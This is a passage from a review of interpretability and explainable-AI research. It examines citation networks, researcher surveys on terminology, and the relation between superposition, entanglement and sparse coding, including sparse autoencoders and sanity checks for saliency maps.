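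Low citation rates to old work are weak evidence of neglect, because authors often stop citing an idea once everybody knows it. Successful work can even disappear from the network as a separate area. After 2010, the algorithm no longer found a separate group for regression models, a basic tool of statistics, because papers in that area had so many links to other areas.

A low score also matters little if two areas have nothing to offer each other. Cunningham and Greene therefore estimated how often each pair of areas ought to cite each other, and called a large shortfall a "knowledge gap". They based the estimate on how similar the papers' titles and abstracts were, as measured by a language model trained on scientific text, and how similar the two areas' citation links to the rest of the network were. If the estimated rate for the pair of areas above were 2%, and there were only 10 citations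 between them, the actual rate would be 0.5% and the shortfall 1.5 percentage points.

Counterfactual explanations, contrastive explanations, visual analytics and brain-tumour imaging had the largest total shortfalls in links. A counterfactual explanation states what small change to the input would have changed the decision, and a contrastive one states why the system gave one answer rather than another. Papers on counterfactual explanations had fewer links than expected with brain-tumour imaging, general deep-learning classification, scene recognition, object detection and chatbots. Papers on contrastive explanations had the same gaps, except that variable importance took the place of object detection.

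Most of these gaps are between a method and a field that might use it. Cunningham and Greene describe the others as gaps between applied areas with similar topics, such as different strands of medical imaging. None of the gaps they highlight is between two names for the same method. Even counterfactual and contrastive explanations, which overlap as ideas, are not among each other's five largest gaps.

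This is weak evidence against the theory that different words kept researchers apart. The evidence would be stronger if the method were good at finding synonyms. When two groups describe the same technique in different terms, the language model may rate their abstracts as less similar. That would lower the predicted number of citations, so the shortfall in actual citations would shrink or disappear. Language models recognize many synonyms, which limits the problem, but it affects exactly the cases where different vocabulary would have separated researchers most.

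Some of the gaps may also be harmless. A counterfactual explanation suits someone who wants to know how to get a loan next time, but it is less obvious how one would help a radiologist who wants software to trace the outline of a tumour. Abstracts in the two areas could be similar simply because they mention neural networks and medical or personal decisions.

### Interpretability research within NLP

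Some critics say that interpretability research has little effect on how people build language systems. Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) tested this in *From Insights to Actions* by surveying NLP researchers and building a citation network. The network includes papers from ACL and EMNLP, two leading NLP conferences, between 2018 and 2023, along with the papers they cite and the papers that cite them. It contains 185,384 papers and 786,376 citations. The conferences sort submissions into subject tracks, and 477 of their papers are in the interpretability and analysis track.

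The team measured how well each paper connects the others using betweenness centrality, which is how often the shortest chains of citations between other pairs of papers run through that paper. A high score suggests that the paper connects literatures that would otherwise be further apart. Among conference papers published since 2020, the interpretability track had the second-highest median score, after large language models.

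Most citations to interpretability papers also came from outside the track. However, Mosbach and colleagues had to use a classifier to estimate the subject of most papers in the network, and in one hand-labelled sample it recognized only 42% of the interpretability papers. Citations from the interpretability papers it missed were counted as coming from outside the track, which would exaggerate the track's influence.

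The team repeated the count using only conference papers whose track they knew. Of 2,283 citations to interpretability papers, 846 came from within the track, leaving about 63% from outside. This is good evidence that interpretability research has readers elsewhere in NLP, but it is also fairly ordinary, since the track was near the middle in how much it cited itself. Contact depends heavily on the subject. Within this smaller network, papers on large language models devoted 11.2% of their references to interpretability, compared with 1.3% for papers on sentiment analysis.

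Researchers cited the leading interpretability papers most often as background, and less often to use their methods. Semantic Scholar's software rated 22 of the 50 most-cited papers outside interpretability as highly influenced by at least one interpretability paper. Even so, 456 papers outside the interpretability track drew heavily on its ten most-cited papers, and about a third of them proposed new methods, including techniques for reducing bias in language models.

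Interpretability researchers in NLP use many specialist terms, such as "probing" and "diagnostic classifier", but other NLP researchers still cite them. The two groups attend the same conferences and often study the same models. This citation pattern fits the view that contact matters more than vocabulary, although nobody has measured how much the tracks differ in wording.

It also has a narrow scope, since "outside" here mostly means elsewhere in NLP. Mosbach and colleagues cite work by Wahle and others showing that NLP as a whole has become more insular. Interpretability researchers can be central to NLP without exchanging ideas with HCI or law, and the network doesn't show whether such exchange happens.

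### Co-authorship in AI safety and AI ethics

The dispute between AI safety and AI ethics researchers is a useful comparison. Safety researchers mostly worry about losing control of powerful systems, and much mechanistic interpretability research developed among them. Ethics researchers mostly study present harms such as discrimination, and many of them work on fairness and transparency. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, examined who writes papers with whom. They searched the proceedings of twelve conferences from 2020 to 2025 for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, then used a language model to remove irrelevant papers, which left 6,442.

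One co-authorship study classified each paper by the proportion of safety and ethics terms it matched, and each author by the papers they had written. Among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of co-authorship links joined people from the same camp. The real network was significantly more divided than networks in which the labels were shuffled among authors, and than networks in which the links were randomly rewired while each author kept the same number of them. Only 16.9% of pairs with one author from each camp were connected within five steps, compared with 21.5% when the labels were shuffled.

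The division is probably real, but the 83.1% figure exaggerates it. Any two co-authors share at least one paper, which helps determine both their labels, so their labels will tend to agree even if neither prefers to work within one camp. Shuffling the labels removes this built-in agreement, which makes the random networks too low a baseline. More than half of the 4,564 authors also had a mixed record, which suggests that the two communities overlap.

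Roytburg and Miller found that the best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest routes between the safety and ethics camps, which they take to mean that the exchange depends on a few individuals. However, the figure was still 52.9% with shuffled labels, so most of the concentration comes from the general shape of the network, in which a few prolific people connect everyone else.

Differences in vocabulary are unlikely to explain the divide between AI safety and AI ethics research. Roytburg and Miller write that the subfields often share terminology, though "alignment" means different things in each, and that safety researchers' work on "interpretability" and ethics researchers' work on "transparency" both concern opaque models. But the disagreement they describe is about priorities. Some ethics researchers think talk of distant catastrophe distracts from people suffering harm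 now, while some engineers find calls for justice too vague to act on. Several of the twelve conferences are large, general ones open to both groups, so access to a common venue was evidently not enough to bring them together.

Co-authorship is also a strict measure of contact between researchers, who can read, use and cite the work of people they would never write a paper with. Roytburg and Miller acknowledge that their network doesn't capture this kind of influence.

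### Papers that the networks miss

Most of these teams chose which papers to include at least partly by searching for words, which is awkward when studying vocabulary. Jacovi's search accepted a paper only if its title and abstract matched at least two of 20 terms, such as "explainability", "saliency" and "counterfactual explanation". The list didn't include "intelligible", the older HCI word, or "probing" or "mechanistic". The search would have excluded a paper whose abstract mentioned interpretability once and otherwise discussed probes.

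The search produced 3,101 papers. Jacovi added 766 from lists that other people had compiled and 1,357 by following citations, then removed 25 mistaken entries. Even with these additions, a group that used its own words and had no citation links with XAI would probably be missing, so the network may look better connected than the research is.

| Source | How the team chose papers | Latest papers | Likely omissions |
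|---|---|---|---|
| Abdul and colleagues | Expert choice and keywords, then papers citing the core | Around the start of 2018 | Work that cites none of the core |
| Jacovi | Keywords, existing lists and citations | 2022 | Work in other vocabularies |
| Cunningham and Greene | Jacovi's papers and their citation neighbours | 2023 | Groups without citation links to XAI |
| Mosbach and colleagues | Two NLP conferences, with references and citing papers | Conferences up to 2023 | Forum posts, company blogs, many machine-learning papers |
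| Roytburg and Miller | Keywords and a language model, at twelve conferences | 2025 | Journals, preprints and blogs |

Papers that use the same words often draw on different sources. In *Multiplex coupling*, Aria, Cuccurullo and Spano (2026) find each paper's nearest neighbours separately by shared references and by shared terms. They applied this method to three collections of papers, one of them on management, and found that references and terms gave largely complementary information.

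Aria and colleagues also cite earlier comparisons, including one of cardiovascular research, that found only weak agreement between groupings by citation and groupings by topic. So if XAI researchers who write about the same topic cite different sources, their field may be no worse than medicine in this respect.

This approach offers a better way to look for duplicated work. It finds papers that are more similar in topic than chance would explain, but not in references. Two communities studying the same problem separately would produce this pattern. The approach would still miss communities that also used different terms, because their papers would appear unrelated in both topic and references.

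Mosbach and colleagues acknowledge that their network leaves out "a vast amount" of mechanistic work on LessWrong, the AI Alignment Forum and Anthropic's site. It therefore misses any credit that mechanistic researchers gave to earlier NLP research in blog posts, and anything that NLP researchers learned from such posts. As a result, a network of conference papers could make the two communities look more separate than they are.

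Even a complete network would not show whether a missing citation did any harm. An engineer can learn a method from a software package or a colleague without reading the original paper. Authors also cite papers they have barely read, and Abdul and colleagues mention a report of shallow citation at CHI, HCI's main conference.

### Mechanistic interpretability and XAI

No published study appears to have counted the citations between mechanistic interpretability and XAI. This is a serious omission because Saphra and Wiegreffe collected complaints that the mechanistic community ignores other research, and no one has checked how often this happens to NLP research or to the wider XAI literature.

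Timing is part of the reason, since Jacovi's collection ends in 2022 and Cunningham and Greene's in 2023, before most of the growth in mechanistic interpretability. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) counts 100 mechanistic interpretability papers across three venues in 2025, after 3.7-fold growth.

A new study would also have to decide which papers count as mechanistic, and recent surveys differ widely on this. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) excludes "purely surface-level explanations" and methods that only vary the input to a black box, which rules out LIME and similar tools. This is reasonable for a review of mechanistic methods, but a citation network limited to such papers would contain hardly any links to XAI, because the selection would already have removed most of the XAI papers.

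*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) takes a much broader view of mechanistic interpretability, including neural network research from as early as 1986 in its history and describing how scattered research communities increasingly converged under the term. On this view, many older papers on language and vision would count as mechanistic, and citations to them as citations within the field. The same reference lists could show two isolated communities or a single connected one, depending on what "mechanistic" means.

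Searching for the term would not solve this because, as Kowalska and Kwaśnicka point out, many researchers who work on related topics may not know that the name applies to them. Saphra and Wiegreffe's rule classifies a paper by how its lead authors entered the field, so it doesn't depend on the paper's wording. Someone would have to apply the rule by hand, but a random sample of a few hundred papers and forum posts would probably be enough to tell whether mechanistic researchers cite earlier work less than others do.

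## What surveys and interviews with researchers show

Since 2020, several teams have surveyed or interviewed people who study or use explanation methods, because reference lists don't show whether a term confused someone. Many interviewees wanted clearer terms, but most of the practical obstacles they described had little to do with terminology.

### NLP researchers' views of interpretability

Mosbach and colleagues ran a survey alongside their citation network. Between March and June 2024 they advertised it through their own contacts, social media and NLP mailing lists, and received 138 responses. They report that 61% of respondents did not work on interpretability, which is also the share who didn't tick "Science of LMs" (language models) as a research area. That category also included scaling laws and learning theory, so the share who did not work on interpretability may be somewhat higher.

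Of the 138 respondents, 133 considered interpretability research important. The most common reason, at 90%, was understanding what models can and cannot do. This near-consensus is weak evidence, because it is easy to call a field important. When asked to rate their agreement with two more demanding claims, most respondents thought that without interpretability findings, the last five years of progress in NLP would have been slower but not impossible.

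Survey respondents who worked on interpretability, read more about it than about other topics, or often used its concepts rated its effect on progress lower than other respondents did. Mosbach and colleagues suggest that these insiders may know the field better. Another possible explanation is that insiders were judging the average paper, while outsiders see mainly the famous ones. The survey deliberately left "progress" undefined, so the two groups may have been rating different things.

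When asked how often they used concepts from interpretability research in their daily work, the typical outsider answered "sometimes" and the typical insider "often". The survey's examples came from both sides of the dispute over "mechanistic" research. Probing was an established NLP technique, while "induction heads" and "residual stream" (the running total that each layer of a language model reads and adds to) came from Anthropic researchers. The answers suggest that specialist vocabulary reaches other NLP researchers, but they don't show which community's terms spread most widely. Among outsiders, 60% said that interpretability work gave them research ideas.

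Mosbach and colleagues analysed 42 answers to an optional question about what was missing from the field. About ten people (25%) wanted a bigger picture or a more unified understanding. About four (10%) mentioned the lack of agreed, reliable methods, which makes it unclear how to evaluate the work. Other common complaints were that the research was not useful in practice and did not improve models.

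Mosbach and colleagues do not list terminology among the complaints they report, so the 25% figure does not show that divided vocabularies have fragmented the field. They took the request for unity as a call to look for general truths about models instead of results about a single one, and a shared glossary would not supply such truths.

### Interviews about the terms

One of the earlier interview studies, *What Do People Really Want When They Say They Want "Explainable AI?"* (Brennen, 2020), concluded that inconsistent terminology was hindering discussion. Brennen, who worked at In-Q-Tel, an investment firm that serves US intelligence agencies, drew on 40 interviews and two focus groups held over nine months. The other main finding was that people wanted explainable AI for different purposes, including debugging models, understanding bias and building trust.

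Different purposes may account for much of the inconsistent terminology, as Preece and colleagues argued in 2018. If so, people would still have different needs even if they agreed on a definition.

The word "transparency" also means different things to different groups. *Understanding Stakeholders' Perceptions and Needs Across the LLM Supply Chain* (2024) reports interviews with 71 people at ten private organisations, all of whom developed or used large language models. The interviewees generally associated explainability with the model itself, and thought transparency also covered information beyond the model. Lipton, by contrast, used "transparency" for properties of the model and its training. An analysis of a model's weights might well fall short of what one of these organisations expects when a researcher promises transparency.

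The most detailed evidence on "explainability" and "interpretability" comes from Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*. They contacted 94 people and interviewed 15, from nine countries, between December 2023 and September 2024. Five or six were academics (the paper gives both counts) and the rest worked in industry.

Seven of the 15 said that "explainability" and "interpretability" were interchangeable. Yet ten associated explainability with a model's outputs, and ten associated interpretability with its inner workings. So at least two people called the words interchangeable but still linked explainability to outputs. Perhaps they could tell the words apart but rarely needed to.

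The majority's usage matches Kowalska and Kwaśnicka's definitions and is the opposite of Rogha's. It also matches one of the three positions that Zhong found in the literature, in which interpretation concerns how a model works and explanation concerns why it produced a result. So there may be a rough convention, though many papers depart from it.

Participants from industry used the terms more consistently than academics. Dhaini and colleagues see a gap between the two groups that may hinder the adoption of explanation methods in practice. With so few academics in the sample, the difference could easily be due to chance. It could also arise because academics read more of the literature, where definitions conflict.

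Most participants wanted common definitions. They thought these would make the field easier to understand, especially for newcomers, and would help companies adopt its methods. A data scientist at a delivery company argued that developers of products that affect people's lives need proper definitions to be sure they are building those products correctly.

However, terminology was a small part of what participants said about practical difficulties. Dhaini and colleagues identified ten challenges, relying mainly on the participants from industry. One was a "lack of formalism", which covered ambiguous terms along with missing standards and guidelines. Others included heavy computing requirements, poorly maintained software, unclear regulations and the difficulty of evaluating explanations. The seven solutions participants proposed included better software, benchmarks, faster methods and explanations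 suited to each audience, but not a shared set of definitions.

The interviewers sent the questions in advance and, near the start of each interview, asked the participant to define and distinguish the two words. This probably made participants more inclined to say definitions matter. The solutions participants proposed are a better guide to their priorities, since they came up with these themselves.

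Although the 15 academics and practitioners disagreed about the words, they all used LIME or SHAP, two similar attribution tools. Some also used a few other methods, such as gradient-based attribution, but the two groups had largely settled on the same methods.

### Definitions and the choice of method

Another survey found much more variety in the methods people used. *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 43 researchers and practitioners, 34 of whom had used post-hoc explanation methods. These 34 named 40 different methods. Feature attribution alone had 24 mentions, covering 16 techniques. Eight people said they had not known which method to choose, and 15 said they had not known how to check the quality of an explanation.

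Moshkovitz and colleagues blame this clutter on a lack of clear definitions, but their survey can't establish the cause. As they acknowledge, people with different tasks may legitimately need different methods. Respondents also chose methods for practical reasons. Eighteen picked a method because it was easy to implement or well documented, and 16 because it was popular, compared with ten who cited rigorous research. The survey's list of possible challenges didn't include confusing terminology, so it couldn't measure how common that problem was.

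Moshkovitz and colleagues want researchers to define what they are explaining and to whom, precisely enough that others can test whether a method succeeds. This requires more than agreeing on what a word means. Counterfactual explanations meet this standard because finding the smallest change that would alter a decision is a clear goal. Research that extracts "concepts" from a model often does not, because nobody has settled what counts as a concept. Researchers could all use that word and still be unable to tell whether a method had worked.

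To see how often papers define their aims, the team had a language model answer questions about 617 papers from three leading machine-learning conferences. By the model's count, only 11% contained a formal definition of explainability or interpretability. The team checked 25 of the model's answers across all the questions and agreed with 22. That error rate of around 12% is about as large as the 11% figure, so the true share could be quite different.

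*Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI* (2026) examines what information people need from an AI system to act, and reports that a lack of agreed terms made it difficult to transfer findings between studies. Earlier papers differed on what counts as an action, what information an explanation can contain, and where the interface ends and the AI system begins. Two teams could therefore both report that explanations led to "action" but have measured different outcomes.

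Inconsistent terms could plausibly cause this problem, and better definitions could reduce it. But the authors mention it while presenting their own catalogue of terms as the remedy, and they don't estimate how many findings went unused.

### Who answered the questions

| Source | Respondents | Students and academics | Asked directly about terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosbach and colleagues | 138 members of the NLP community | 107 | No |
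| *Understanding Stakeholders' Perceptions and Needs Across the LLM Supply Chain* | 71 people who develop or use language models | None | Yes |
| Dhaini and colleagues | 15 people working on explainable NLP | 5 or 6 | Yes |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues | 34 users of post-hoc methods | 24 | No |

None of these samples was random. People who care about interpretability are more likely to answer a survey about it, which probably inflated the number who called it important. Doctoral students made up 41% of Mosbach and colleagues' respondents, and only five respondents were full professors. Someone who entered the field in 2022 is less likely to recognise that a new method repeats one from 2017, so a sample with more senior researchers might have complained more about duplicated work.

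The surveys also reached few people from the communities whose vocabularies differ most. Mosbach and colleagues recruited within NLP and put law in the same category as philosophy and neuroscience. Dhaini and colleagues looked for people with experience in NLP and explanation methods. Many HCI researchers would probably not have qualified, nor would a lawyer who uses "explanation" to mean a justification for a decision.

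Differences in how questions are worded make results hard to compare. In Dhaini and colleagues' study, 11 of 15 participants said that current methods were not sufficient for their goals, while in Moshkovitz and colleagues' study, 26 of 34 said that the methods had helped them moderately or significantly. Both groups could be describing the same experience, since a method can help people without being sufficient for their goals.

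Researchers can only report problems they have noticed. If an unfamiliar term keeps a researcher from finding an earlier paper, the researcher won't know that anything went wrong. Surveys will therefore tend to miss duplicated work and overlooked results. They may also exaggerate the harm from inconsistent definitions, which anyone who reads two papers can spot and report.

Researchers could at least measure whether people disagree as much as they think they do. *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (2025) did this for another contested word. Respondents said which criteria they associated with intelligence and how widely they thought others in their field shared their notion of it. The survey received 303 complete and 86 partial responses, and the paper concludes from the number of dropouts that even interested researchers may struggle to specify what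 they mean. None of the studies of explanation methods compared actual disagreement with perceived disagreement.

### How the answers compare with citations

In the survey, NLP researchers who work outside interpretability said that they used its concepts. The citation network also showed that most citations to interpretability papers came from outside the interpretability track. Among survey respondents, 72% called interpretability research very important for work on bias and societal implications, and 63% for work on reasoning and factual knowledge. These topics were also well represented among the papers that drew heavily on interpretability research.

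Survey respondents considered interpretability least important for engineering large language models, and 31% said it was not important at all. Yet papers in the conference track on large language models often cited interpretability research. These findings seem to conflict, probably because the survey used "engineering" for matters such as training a model across many machines, while the conference track covered much more.

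The evidence conflicts more seriously on how much interpretability research has contributed. Nearly all respondents called it important, but more than half of the most-cited papers outside the field showed no strong influence from it. Insiders rated the research more critically than outsiders did, and their ratings fit this result better.

Participants in Dhaini and colleagues' interviews used the same keywords to mean different things. Researchers may therefore disagree about what keywords mean even though, as Jacovi found, XAI papers had converged on common ones.

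The survey also showed some contact between the two communities that the citation network could have missed. When Mosbach and colleagues asked respondents which papers had influenced their work, some named mechanistic research from blogs and elsewhere outside the NLP conferences. Of the 29 papers that more than one person named, about five dealt with mechanistic interpretability and seven with probing. So at least some NLP researchers were reading work from the mechanistic community in 2024, the year Saphra and Wiegreffe described the divide between the two groups.

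## Superposition and entanglement: one problem under two names?

Comparing the histories of two methods can reveal duplicated work that surveys miss. The most discussed possible example involves a basic obstacle to understanding neural networks: many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Since 2020, mechanistic researchers have explained this by superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions. Other machine-learning researchers had been writing about "entangled" representations since at least 2012. In 2023, MIT researcher Stephen Casper argued that the two groups were working on the same problem under different names.

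Superposition and entanglement overlap, but they are not the same. Superposition is more closely related to sparse coding, a technique from the 1990s that mechanistic researchers knew about and used.

### Storing three concepts in two dimensions

A layer with two neurons produces two numbers, which we can plot as a point on a plane. If the layer stores two concepts, it can give each its own axis, and neither interferes with the other. A plane has no third axis at right angles to both, but the network can give three concepts directions 120 degrees apart, like the hour hand of a clock at 12, 4 and 8.

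To store an active concept, the network moves the point one unit in that concept's direction. To read a concept back, it measures how far the point lies along that direction. Each move also shifts the point half a unit backwards along the other two directions, because the cosine of 120 degrees is −0.5. So when only the first concept is active, the three readings are

1, −0.5, −0.5

The network then turns negative numbers into zero and is left with 1, 0, 0, which is exactly right. When the first two concepts are active, each reads 1 − 0.5, and the third picks up −0.5 from both:

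0.5, 0.5, −1

After zeroing, this becomes 0.5, 0.5, 0. The network has recovered the right two concepts, but at half strength. If all three are active, the moves cancel out and the point returns to the origin, as if none were active.

The arrangement therefore works well only if the concepts rarely occur together. If each is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, only about 1% of the inputs with any active concept have more than one. If each were active on half of inputs, that figure would be 57%, and the network might do better to drop the third concept and store the other two properly.

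Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, tested whether training actually produces such arrangements. They built small networks that squeeze a list of made-up features, x, into a shorter list, h, and then try to reconstruct the original:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of W is one feature's direction, WᵀW contains the overlaps between directions, b contains a constant for each feature, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training minimised the squared error, giving more weight to important features. When five features of varying importance shared two dimensions and were active most of the time, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When the features were rarely active, it stored more of them, in overlapping directions. Five equally important features, each active 5% of the time, formed a regular pentagon.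 Without the ReLU, the networks never stored more features than they had dimensions.

The team also worked out what share of a dimension each feature gets:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² ÷ Σⱼ(Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)²

Here Wᵢ is the feature's direction and Ŵᵢ is the same direction scaled to length 1. In the triangle, each feature gets 1 ÷ (1 + 0.25 + 0.25), or two thirds of a dimension, so the three features together take up exactly two dimensions. In a network with 400 features and 30 dimensions, the shares clustered around fractions such as 1/2, where two features point in opposite directions, and 3/4, where four features form a tetrahedron.

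Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI reproduced parts of this work, so superposition in toy networks is well established. Elhage and colleagues were much less sure about superposition in real networks, and thought the neat geometry was probably at least partly a quirk of their setup.

### Recovering the concepts

In a toy network, the researcher knows what the features are. In a real one, the researcher sees only the activations and has to work out both the directions and which of them are active. Sparse coding is a way to do this. It approximates each activation x as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, and Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write the usual objective as

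L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

averaged over many activations. The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between x and its approximation x̂. The second adds up the sizes of the coefficients z, which are the amounts of each direction used, and λ sets how heavily to penalise them.

The penalty matters because a dictionary with more directions than dimensions can build the same point in many ways. In the triangle example, when the first two concepts are active, we can reach the point with 1 unit each of the first two directions. We can also reach it with 2, 2 and 1 units of the three directions, since equal amounts of all three cancel. Neither combination has any reconstruction error, but the penalty is 2λ for the first and 5λ for the second. Sparse coding therefore picks the first combination, which correctly uses only the two active concepts.

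Sparse autoencoders approximate this with an encoder, which guesses the coefficients, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activation:

z = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b_d) + bₑ)

x̂ = W_d z + b_d

The columns of W_d are the dictionary, and training adjusts all the weights and constants to reduce L. Classic sparse-coding algorithms search for good coefficients for each data point, whereas the encoder computes them in a single step.

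Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, tried several of the classic algorithms before choosing the autoencoder. They chose it partly because it could scale to their 8 billion activations, and partly because they worried that a stronger algorithm might recover information that the network itself couldn't use. In the triangle, for example, the network reads two active concepts at half strength, while a thorough search would find both at full strength.

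The team studied a language model with one layer of 512 neurons. One neuron responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 directions and studied one with 4,096 in detail. Some of its directions responded to Arabic script, for example, and others to DNA sequences. One member of the team rated how interpretable neurons and directions were, without knowing which was which. The median neuron scored zero, meaning that he couldn't guess what it represented. The median direction scored 12, and the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable.

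### Earlier work on the same ideas

Most of the ideas were old by then. In 1989 the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe discussed, under the heading of distributed coding, how a group of neurons could represent more items than it has members. In 1996 Olshausen and Field showed that sparse coding could explain how cells in the visual cortex respond to images. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) describe this as superposition "under a different name" and as one of the founding observations of computational neuroscience.

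The term "entanglement" comes from machine learning. In 2012 Bengio and colleagues called for networks that "disentangle the factors of variation" in their data, such as the lighting and the object's angle in a photograph. Many researchers took up this goal, mostly by training networks that generate images.

NLP researchers came to sparse coding through word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent words. In 2015 Faruqui and colleagues turned ordinary word vectors into longer, sparse ones that people found easier to interpret. In 2018 Subramanian and colleagues did something similar with a sparse autoencoder called SPINE. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite SPINE and six other papers from the same period or later to show that NLP researchers had long been interested in sparse encoding before it became a speciality of mechanistic interpretability.

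NLP researchers had even used the word "superposition" before. In 2016 Arora and colleagues argued that the vector for a polysemous word, one with several meanings, is a superposition of vectors for its separate meanings. The vector for "bank", for example, would combine a financial part and a riverside part. In 2020 Olah and colleagues used "polysemantic" for neurons that respond to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars.

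Researchers studying image classifiers reached much the same mathematics by a different route. In 2023, the year of Anthropic's sparse autoencoder paper, Fel and colleagues showed that several XAI methods for extracting concepts from these classifiers were forms of dictionary learning, which is what computer scientists call sparse coding.

### Casper's criticism and the replies

Casper mainly criticized the articles that Olah and others published in 2017 and 2020 for barely engaging with research on entanglement, although "entanglement" was the more standard term at the time. He thought the new vocabulary had caused confusion and redundant work, and might have isolated a generation of researchers from one another.

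Casper also gave a more specific example, a 2022 paper in which Anthropic researchers made a network's neurons easier to interpret by having those in the same layer compete with one another. Neural network researchers had used this kind of competition for years, including in AlexNet, the image classifier that helped start the deep-learning boom in 2012. Casper felt the paper made the technique look newer than it was.

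Several readers agreed and said they saw the same insularity in other areas of AI safety research. One objected that groups often work on the same idea under different names and can remember both names. This reader wanted to see an older paper on entanglement with the same points as Anthropic's and similar experiments, because a shared general topic proves little. Casper didn't name one. He replied that the different terms had confused and limited him, and that disentanglement researchers had developed useful methods for building interpretable networks while the safety community had not. Another reader thought reinventing ideas is valuable in itself.

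Casper's own confusion is direct evidence that the terminology caused a problem, though a small one. The complaint about citations is also fair for the earlier articles, but he acknowledged that it applied much less to Elhage and colleagues' 2022 paper. They discuss Bengio's work by name and explain how superposition differs from entanglement, so they clearly knew about the older research by then. The disagreement doesn't seem to have divided researchers permanently. In 2025 Casper co-wrote Sharkey and colleagues' review of open problems, along with researchers from Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

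### Whether the concepts are the same

A representation can be entangled without superposition. Suppose a layer has two neurons and stores two properties of an object, its size and its brightness. The first neuron's activation is size plus brightness, and the second's is size minus brightness. The representation is entangled because both neurons respond to both properties. We can still recover each property, because the two activations add up to twice the size, and their difference is twice the brightness. There is no superposition because the layer stores no more properties than it has dimensions.

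When three concepts share two dimensions, no change of axes can recover all three for every input. Recovering them also depends on knowing that most concepts are inactive most of the time. Researchers can look for better axes when they only want to disentangle a representation, but superposition requires them to find more directions than there are axes.

The two groups also make different assumptions about their data. According to Elhage and colleagues, disentanglement researchers often assume that a few important factors, such as an object's orientation, explain most of it. Superposition is more useful when the data has a very large number of rare features that each matter little. Language models, for example, store facts about people whose names almost never appear in their training text.

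| Term | Meaning | More concepts than dimensions? |
|---|---|---|
| Distributed representation | A concept is spread across several neurons | Not necessarily |
| Entanglement | Individual dimensions mix separate factors | Not necessarily |
| Polysemanticity | One neuron responds to unrelated concepts | Not necessarily |
| Superposition | Concepts share dimensions because there are too many to separate | Always |

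Mechanistic researchers can confuse these terms too. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), a study of individual neurons in language models, warns in an appendix that people commonly mix up superposition, polysemanticity and distributed representations. The difference affects what will fix the problem. Bricken and colleagues first tried to eliminate superposition by training networks in which few neurons, or even just one, could be active at a time. This eliminated superposition, but the neurons were still polysemantic.

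They explain why with the example of a single neuron that is either on or off. One of four features, A to D, is present at a time, and each determines the next word. If the neuron fires only for A, the network predicts A's word perfectly but has to guess among three words the rest of the time. Its average loss, which measures how badly it predicts, is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the network always has to guess between two words, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron, which fires for both features, even though superposition plays no part.

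Casper's charge is therefore too strong if it means superposition and entanglement are the same concept, but some of the older research is still relevant. Elhage and colleagues think superposition may be a major reason why networks are hard to disentangle, and that methods from disentanglement research could help build networks that resist it. If they are right, researchers studying superposition and those studying disentanglement could have learned from each other.

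The match with sparse coding is much closer. Bricken and colleagues call their problem "mathematically identical to the classic problem of dictionary learning". In their view, the larger dictionary separates their work from most disentanglement research, because recovering many coefficients from few numbers is much harder than finding better axes. Elhage and colleagues used results from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse data when the directions are already known, to estimate how much superposition their networks could support.

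Sparse coding already had at least three names. Neuroscientists mostly say "sparse coding", computer scientists say "dictionary learning", and some mathematicians say "sparse frame design". Elhage and colleagues found the technique and listed all three names, so the different vocabularies evidently didn't prevent exchange between the fields, although they may have slowed it. The team couldn't find an established neuroscience term for features stored as directions, and admitted that this might be due to their own ignorance. After publication, readers pointed out further connections the team had missed.

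The new word is also useful because neuroscientists and deep-learning researchers use "distributed representation" in at least two senses. Suppose a brain has to represent sixteen objects, each with one of four shapes and one of four colours. It could use sixteen neurons, one for each object. It would need only eight if it had one for each shape and one for each colour, and only four if it used a binary code, since four on-off neurons have sixteen possible patterns. People have called both of the smaller codes "distributed", but the first merely separates shape from colour, while the second represents more items than there are neurons. Elhage and colleagues use "superposition" only for the second sense.

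### Testing explanations on random networks

Even if superposition was a useful new concept, researchers studying it could have missed warnings from other communities. The best candidate for such a warning is a test from research on saliency maps, which are supposed to show what a network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting from the layers nearest the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so it should change the map.

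The map from a method called Guided Backpropagation hardly changed, even after the team randomised every layer. It looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines objects without any neural network. Plain gradients passed the test, as did Grad-CAM, which highlights regions using one of the network's later layers. Two other methods were harder to judge. After several layers were randomised, their maps still showed the outline of a bird, but many scores had changed sign. Someone judging the maps by eye could easily have thought they still explained the network.

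In a second test, the team shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network to memorise them. The network learned nothing that would help it classify new images, yet Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if those pixels were good evidence for the answer.

These tests aren't definitive. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the results depend on the images used, so a method that fails on one set may pass on another. Guided Backpropagation also passed on specially designed tasks with several objects in each picture.

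Heap and colleagues applied the first test to sparse autoencoders in 2025, citing Adebayo's work. They took Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and replaced the weights with random numbers of similar size. They then trained sparse autoencoders on the original and the random models. To score the results, they had another language model describe what activated each direction, then use that description to identify the words that activated it in new text.

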